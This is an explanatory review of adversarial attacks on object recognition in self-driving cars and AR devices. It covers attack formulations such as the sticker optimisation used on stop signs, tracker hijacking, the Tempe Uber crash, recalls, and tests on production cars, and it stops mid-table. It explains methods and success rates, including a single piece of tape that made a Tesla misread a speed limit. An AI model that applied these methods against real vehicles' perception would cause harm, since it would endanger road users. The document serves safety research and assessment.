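# Adversarial manipulation of object recognition in autonomous vehicles and augmented reality: attacks, consequences and safety assurance

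## How cars and AR devices recognise objects, and how an input can deceive them

Automated vehicles and augmented-reality (AR) devices depend on object-recognition software, which takes in sensor data, mostly camera images, and outputs what is in the scene and where. AR shows virtual content over the user's view of the real world, through glasses, a headset or a phone. Both technologies recognise objects with machine-learning models, which learn from large collections of labelled examples rather than following rules written by people. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately made or altered to make such a model give a wrong output. It is a physical attack if the alteration is in the physical world (a sticker, a sign, an object, a light) rather than in the computer's data.

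Research began with ordinary image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described models that misclassified images only slightly different from ones they classified correctly. On some datasets people could not see the difference, and separately trained models often misclassified the same altered image. The consequences of such an error depend on how the label is used.

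### From camera frame to brakes

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph with a camera running at 30 frames a second travels about 45 cm between frames. Each frame goes first to an object detector, a model that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. Detectors propose many boxes per frame, and the software discards those that score below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the software keeps a stop sign's box that scores 0.87 but discards one that scores 0.45, in which case later stages of the system receive no information about the sign. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an attacker only needs to push either the box's confidence or the probability of its class below the threshold.

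Detectors often make mistakes, so a tracker links their boxes across frames before the car acts on them. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker predicts each followed object's position in the next frame from its last position and velocity. It then matches new boxes to those predictions by how far they overlap, and corrects its estimates. At 30 frames a second, a commonly recommended configuration starts a new track only after 6 frames of steady detection, and deletes a track only after 60 frames without a match. The car therefore ignores a false object that appears for a single frame, and keeps tracking a pedestrian whom the detector misses for half a second.

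Many vehicles add other sensors, such as radar or LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Sensor fusion combines the sensors' data or detections into one picture of the scene. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of review), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish early fusion, which merges low-level data before object detection, from late fusion, which matches the boxes detected from each sensor's data when they overlap enough.

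The planner takes the tracked objects, predicts where the moving ones will go, and chooses a path and speed. A controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The system must be tracking the stop sign before the car comes within its minimum braking distance of the sign, around 15 metres at 30 mph.

Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error can end up affecting the braking. Later stages can also reduce the error or make it worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers that follows sensor errors through the whole chain, give examples of both from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo smooths trajectories before it predicts motion, and it may skip prediction for objects that barely move, which weakens some attacks. But its tracker also treats objects differently by type. In a test with a comparable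 tracker on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues flipped a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker dropped the car's track and its history, so the prediction of where the car would go was lost too.

Some systems replace these stages with a single network that maps the camera image straight to a steering command, so there is no box or label to inspect when something goes wrong.

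Cars also differ in who is responsible for the driving. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) refers to the engineering standard SAE J3016, which grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). Up to level 2, driver-assistance functions may steer and brake, but a human driver remains responsible. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving while it is active. Both kinds of car can brake automatically, but with driver assistance the driver must watch the road and overrule mistakes.

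### From camera frame to caption

An AR device starts with the same kind of frame and ends by showing or saying something to the user. *ViDDAR* (2025) describes a research system that detects virtual content covering something the user needs to see. The AR device captures the scene, draws its overlay, and sends both the raw and the augmented image to a nearby server. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, names the key object in the scene. An object detector then searches for that name and draws a box around the object. If the overlay covers the box, the device makes the overlay more transparent. The detector runs on every frame but the vision-language model runs less often, so a wrong name can persist until the next query replaces it.

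The system in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) has a similar layout. A local server aligns the raw and augmented images in time and space and builds a prompt. A vision-language model in the cloud compares the two images, and the system gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the virtual content is an attack. Other AR applications use the same components to label a machine part or answer a spoken question about the street ahead.

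An autonomous car can brake by itself, but an AR user reads the label or hears the answer and decides what to do. The user can notice a mistake if they can compare the answer with the scene. This is hard when an overlay covers the object it mislabels, or when the user wears the glasses because of poor eyesight. AR also lets an attacker target both the physical scene in front of the camera and the virtual content that the device adds to it.

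### Why small changes add up

The standard definition treats an attack as an optimisation problem. Write x for the input image, a long list of pixel brightnesses, and y for its correct label. Write L for the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change d that does the following:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

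The limit ε keeps each pixel close to its original value. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead. The definition also helps defenders. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) observes that if the loss stays small for every allowed d, no allowed attack can fool the model. However, it is hard to be sure of having found the worst d for a neural network.

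A toy classifier shows where the attacker's leverage comes from. Its input is an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies the brightness of each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a clean photograph scores +3, which the usual logistic formula converts to 95% confidence.

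An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but ten thousand of them lower it by 5. The score falls from +3 to −2, the confidence in "stop sign" falls to 12%, and the label changes. Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because its effects on the score would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.05, a hundredth of the attacker's.

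In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. It grows with the number of pixels, even though the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. For a deep network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction for each pixel that makes the answer worse, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to raise the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which a person can see but which leaves the digits readable. Against GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, they changed the label of an image with steps of 0.007. The formula holds for linear models, but whether linearity is the real cause in deep networks is disputed. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon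 of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that some linear classifiers do not have the problem, and attributes it instead to decision boundaries that lie too close to the data.

### Making an attack survive the street

A pattern tuned to one exact image is brittle. Print it, photograph it from two steps to the left on a cloudy day, and the pixels that reach the model are no longer the ones the attacker computed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, took earlier failures of this kind as their starting point and changed what the attacker optimises. Their method, expectation over transformation, defines a range of viewing conditions t (distance, angle, lighting, camera noise, printing error) and looks for an altered object x′ that works on average across them:

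maximise average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × visible difference between t(x′) and t(x)]

At each step, the computer simulates how the object would look under each of a batch of random conditions, works out which adjustment helps on average, and applies it. The weight λ sets how much priority the attacker gives to keeping the object looking normal.

Athalye and colleagues coloured a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would mistake it for a rifle from many viewpoints. In 100 photographs, a standard classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball coloured to be classified as "espresso" was labelled that way in 59 of 100. Deceiving a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, so most physical attacks do not try to make the change invisible. The attacker confines it to a patch,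 such as part of a sign's face, and alters the pixels there as much as necessary.

Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to affect both whether the model finds an object and how it labels that object. In a moving car, the distance and angle to the object also change with every frame. Zhao and colleagues attacked two widely used detectors, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and reported success rates of up to 92.4% per frame at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. The rates were lower outdoors, at above 60% for YOLO v3 and above 78% for Faster R-CNN.

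### What attackers want and what they know

A hiding attack makes a real object or sign go undetected, so a car may fail to stop. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object or sign that is not there, which can cause hard braking in front of following traffic. In a misclassification attack, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label, such as mistaking one speed limit sign for another. Khan and colleagues add a fourth goal, which applies only to systems with a tracker: shifting an object's apparent position so that it seems to move into or out of the car's lane.

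In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. A grey-box attack uses partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, and a black-box attack uses no knowledge of the internals. Commercial car makers do not publish their models, so an outsider usually relies on a transfer attack, which means designing the pattern on an available model and then using it against the car maker's model.

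How well that works varies a great deal. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) systematically studied transfer by training patterns against single detectors and groups of them, then testing the patterns across models, datasets and object classes. Zhao and colleagues achieved success rates of up to 72% outdoors on detectors they had not designed for. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce Zhao's work by printing the stop-sign images his team had supplied for Faster R-CNN and testing them on another trained copy of that detector. The sign was never hidden within 40 metres, and the average success rate was 5.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two copies was enough to make the attack fail.

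### A fooled frame and a fooled car

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, so it means little without knowing what counts as a trial. Most papers count each frame as a trial, but whether a car stops at a stop line depends on hundreds of frames.

With the tracker settings above, an attacker who wants to erase an object that the car already tracks has to hide it for 60 consecutive frames. If success in each frame were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame would hide the object for any given run of 60 frames only about 30% of the time, and one with a 90% rate would do so about 0.2% of the time. Jia and colleagues concluded that no attack on object detectors published at the time succeeded often enough.

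Wang and colleagues tested this with stop signs. They printed altered signs from earlier papers at full size, filmed them from a driver's line of approach, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used those detection rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, a planner and controllers, travelling at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but the car never ran the stop line.

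Even the 71.2% is less than it seems. It is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres, for the older detector YOLO v2:

| Distance to sign | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Beyond 20 metres, this detector also missed the clean sign. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is about 66%, so the attack accounts for about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

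The attack did affect the newer YOLO v3, but had little effect at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to start braking. At that range, the detector still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames. The car's camera captures about eleven frames over that stretch, and six detections in a row can be enough to start a track. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around braking distance and the sizes at which a sign appears to an approaching car, violations rose by around 70%. The earlier result of zero violations therefore applies to attacks designed without considering the rest of the car. The simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses may well come in clusters, such as at a bad angle or in glare, and a tracker copes less well with those.

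Attackers can also target trackers. Jia and colleagues erased an object's box and replaced it with a slightly shifted one, so that the tracker matched the false box to the real object and inferred a false velocity. On recorded video, this took two to three frames on average. Attacking three frames worked nearly every time, while attacks on detection alone worked at most 25% of the time. A parked car could then appear to cut in front for up to two seconds after the detector had recovered. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect from a fixed pattern on a vehicle. As the viewing angle changed, the vehicle's estimated position shifted by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres. This looked like movement towards the simulated car's path, and the car braked hard. Both results come from datasets and simulation. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues on similar grounds that researchers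 should score attacks by the damage to tracks rather than to single detections.

The most reliable check is a closed-loop test, in which the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change what it sees next. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports such tests with a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street. The tests used 72 disturbances, such as simulated snow, blur and sensor noise, but no deliberate attacks. Some disturbances barely changed the model's per-frame scores on recorded data but caused lane departures or collisions on the road. Others looked severe on recorded data but had little visible effect on the driving. A small change in per-frame scores therefore does not prove that a system is safe.

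### What researchers have tested so far

Tests of that kind are rare in the attack literature. The April 2026 review by Khan and colleagues selected 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published from 2019 to 2025, from 124 candidate papers. In 41 studies, the attacker alters the input, meaning the raw sensor data or the scene that produces it. Seven cover attacks on the processing, such as slowing the tracker or tampering with training data, and six cover attacks on fusion. A study can count in more than one category. Only 15 include any real-world testing, and fewer vary the weather and light. Most rely on recorded datasets or simulators.

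Expense and difficulty explain much of this. A road test needs a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car, and an attack on fusion may need to deceive two or three sensors at once. In a different set of papers, Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against a system with fusion. It is mostly unknown whether a second sensor would have stopped the other 55. Sixteen of the 48 studies in the April review nonetheless recommend fusion as a defence, and Khan and colleagues criticise such recommendations for lacking evidence that fusion would catch the attack in question.

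## The 2018 Tempe crash and what a wrong label can cost

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An ADS still in development was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Nobody was attacking the system, but the car logged how it labelled the woman from moment to moment, so investigators could trace the effect of a wrong label from the sensors to the brakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, published the evidence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

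### The last six seconds

The ADS used LiDAR, radar and cameras to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and from a goal that depended on the label. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from the pedestrian's movement if it kept the "pedestrian" label.

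Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and started again. The NTSB's timeline shows how often that happened:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (LiDAR) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
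| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
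| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her, but when the LiDAR picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. For the next four seconds, it predicted either that she would stay still, if her label had just changed, or that she would travel up the next lane, parallel to the car, if the label lasted. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software kept discarding them. Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect in a comparable tracker by flipping a car's label to "motorcycle".

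The car slowed slightly for a planned right turn at the next intersection, not in response to her.

By the time the software placed the pedestrian in the car's path, only an emergency manoeuvre could avoid her. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the automated driving system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and in that case the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

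The pause raised the impact speed less than one might expect. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if the car had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit restricted how quickly braking could increase. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation. With that limit, the impact speed from the same starting point would have been about 23 mph.

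### Perception, design and supervision

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB considered such perception errors normal in a system under development and expected Uber to plan for them. Uber had not done so adequately. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block, but the software had no goal to assign to a pedestrian who did that.

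Several design faults made the perception fault more dangerous. The software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, paused before emergency braking, and did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. Under its own limits, it needed about 41 metres to stop from the speed it was travelling, so a correct prediction made a little over two seconds before impact would still have left enough room to stop.

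Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

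Supervision failed too. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the operator-facing cameras.

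The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list the wrong label as a separate cause.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through newer software, which kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber told the NTSB that this version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version had many other changes, so the result does not show how much difference the tracking fix made.

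### Missed objects and false objects

A car that fails to detect an object can drive into it, as the car in Tempe did after a wrong prediction. A false detection can make the car brake so suddenly that the vehicle behind hits it. Researchers have triggered such braking deliberately, for example with projected images.

Uber's pause was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, but it also delayed the response to a real person. Raising a detector's confidence threshold involves a similar trade-off, since the detector reports fewer false objects but misses more real ones. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in autonomous mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB did not give their causes, so it is unclear whether false detections contributed.

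A worked example shows what a delay costs. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes steadily at 7 m/s², its braking distance is:

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres

One lost second therefore uses up as much road as the whole stop. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead. A car that brakes immediately stops with about 6 metres to spare. A car that starts a second late has only 6.1 metres left to brake in, and hits the pedestrian at:

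√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 6.1) ≈ 10.4 m/s, or 37 km/h

If the pedestrian were 14 metres away, the late car would hit them at almost full speed.

A hiding attack needs to work for only part of the car's approach if it delays the first detection at a critical moment. At 30 frames a second, a one-second delay means hiding the object for 30 frames. Such a delay is harder to cause once the car is tracking the object.

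Drivers behind a car face a similar problem when it brakes for a false object. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes as hard as the car in front, but 1.5 seconds later, needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it.

### When a sensor error reaches the brakes

Most sensor errors do not lead to a crash. For each type of attack, Zhang and colleagues mapped the steps from the first sensor error to a physical consequence and noted what each step requires.

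A recognition error usually has to last across frames to affect driving. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. Once a false detection gets through, a tracker can prolong it by filling in the frames where the attack fails.

The error also has to affect something close to a moving car. A false vehicle far down the road does not make the planner brake hard, and it is difficult to create one within 5 metres by firing lasers at a modern LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues describe a more feasible attack, in which the false vehicle appears at medium range and moves. The prediction stage projects the false vehicle's path forward until it conflicts with the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid a predicted collision that would not happen.

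If the car uses sensor fusion, the incorrect reading has to outweigh those from the other sensors. The attacker may also need precise control over the error. Weather, lighting and ignorance of the car's software make that harder. Finally, the error has to matter given the road layout and the car's intended route. A false object in a lane the car will never enter may have no effect.

In Tempe, most of these conditions arose by accident. The label kept changing, but the predicted path stayed wrong for about four seconds. The LiDAR's "unknown object" classification replaced a radar detection that had included a speed. The woman was crossing where the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing, and she was very close by the time it detected the conflict. Nobody was trying to produce a particular error, so precision did not matter.

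Two experts drew each of these maps by hand from published research, using broad ratings such as "low" and "high". The maps help show where an attack is likely to fail, but they do not give the probability of a crash. They also exclude cars in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands.

### Recalls and investigations

Recent US cases include errors in both directions. The most serious involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog. FSD often failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before the crash. NHTSA found other crashes in Tesla's records in which the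 system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. According to the opening notice, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven into closed roads. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software reportedly could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that two more recalls in November covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, which had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

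California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" days before the November recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. As of 28 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. Some of these cases may not involve missed objects, since a car can detect the cones and still enter a closed lane if it misjudges which lane they close.

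The main example of false detections is "phantom braking" in Teslas, which NHTSA investigated from February 2022 to 29 June 2026. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. Drivers typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the deceleration limit of Uber's ADS.

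NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla released updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not amount to finding that no defect exists.

The Tesla cases suggest that missed objects are the more dangerous error. But the drivers who experienced phantom braking could override it, and typically did so by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so phantom braking may cause collisions there even though it did not in the Tesla cases.

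The harm an error causes also depends on the car's speed. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which drives a car slowly through a car park to its owner. Electrek reports 159 incidents, 97 of them involving crashes, but no injuries. NHTSA accepted Tesla's six software updates as an adequate response, and there was no recall.

### Deliberate interference on public roads

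In the best-known interference with driverless cars, protesters in San Francisco in 2023 immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploits the cars' cautious design and needs no knowledge of their software. It is a borderline case of an adversarial input, because the cone is real and the car may well recognise it correctly. The harm comes from a stationary car blocking the road. The NTSB also recorded two incidents before the Tempe crash in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped Uber test car. Both involved damage to the vehicle rather than an attack on its object recognition.

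Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA attributed any of the crashes described above to an adversarial input. That does not rule out such a crash elsewhere, and one could be hard to identify. The Tempe investigators relied on detailed logs and a sensor replay that Uber supplied. NHTSA had less evidence in the FSD case. Tesla reported that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported. An attacker can also remove a sticker or switch off a projector before anyone inspects the scene. To the driver, an appearing attack could feel just like phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply on an empty road.

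## Altered stop and speed-limit signs tested on production cars

Most physical attacks on traffic-sign recognition use printed stickers or posters, which are cheap. Many cars now have a camera that reads signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US sell cars with such cameras. These cars usually show the sign on the dashboard, and some can also use the speed limit to set their cruise control. For years, researchers tested their attacks almost entirely on models they had built or downloaded.

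### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known of these attacks is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* and presented at a computer-vision conference in 2018. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a speed-limit sign. To people, the stickers were meant to look like graffiti. The method searches for a pattern d that does the following:

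minimise λ × size of (M × d) + N(d) + average over images x of L(x + M × d, target label)

The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker cannot control the background. N penalises colours that a printer reproduces badly. L is the loss for the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small changes. Athalye and colleagues had averaged over simulated viewing conditions in the same way, but Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles because they expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects.

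Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on two classifiers of their own, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier gave the attacker's label, "speed limit 45", in all 15 photographs, and the second gave "speed limit 80" in 12. In the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. They concluded that changes in distance and angle do not protect a classifier, and that an attack that succeeds in both tests would probably work in the conditions cars commonly encounter.

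Their evidence for cars was weaker than that suggests. They cropped each image by hand before classifying it, so that it showed little but the sign. When the crops were partly random, the rate at which the classifiers output the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still mislabelled the sign at least 90% of the time.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, thought the attack had worked because the images were closely cropped. They ran two standard object detectors on the same images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears at a different size and position each time. Close cropping removes most of that variation. In the group's earlier drive-by test, *NO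 Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), printed signs had rarely caused an error. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that worked on a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to lower the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image, moving and rotating the sign at random during the optimisation. Outdoors, the new stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames, but from Faster R-CNN, which they were not designed against, in only 18.9%. The videos began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. That is within a car's braking distance at 30 mph, so a car at that speed would have had to detect the sign before the recording started to stop in time. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a real car would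 act on a majority of frames, and left open whether the attack could defeat a complete driving system.

### The first tests on real cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics supplier, tested a production car's sign reader. They generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs and displayed them on a television screen in front of a camera. They kept those that most reliably fooled a second classifier, printed a selection at full size, and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

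About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. All the printed signs had already passed a demanding selection, so the 40% is a poor guide to how an untested sign would do. It also includes signs that froze the sign reader for about a minute instead of changing its reading. However, Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, though it would be a success in an attack meant to hide the sign.

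The test that drew the most press attention came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers put four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, which made two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. They then removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would fail, but it still worked with only one short piece of black tape on the "3". MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) described the change as one that a passing driver would almost never notice.

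One of the Teslas could set its cruise control speed from the sign. It began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This happened only with the first version of the feature and when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way. The camera came from Mobileye, whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles, but the test covered one older version. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car did not make the mistake in a very limited test. Tesla and Mobileye had no plans to change the older system.

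McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", and according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), the company did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. The result is still important because the error changed the car's speed, not just its display. The final alteration also needed no optimisation. The researchers found it by trial and error on the real camera, which anyone with access to the same car could do.

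### Three attacks on four cars

Each of these tests covered one maker's system. Wang and colleagues, the team behind the 2023 stop-sign simulation plus one new member, wanted to know whether the published attacks worked on production cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), only four of which they tested, and called the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both.

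They chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked as physical transfer attacks:

- RP2, in its version for detectors.
- SIB, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, named after the title *Seeing isn't Believing*.
- FTE, which Wei Jia, Zhaojun Lu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* and which had reportedly worked on one unnamed production car.

None of the three attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original target models. The team then designed each attack on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, two available models that served as surrogates for the unknown model in the car. The four cars had five sign functions in total, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function, and the team ran each one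 three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign as it passed. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, 25 mph sign |
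|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |

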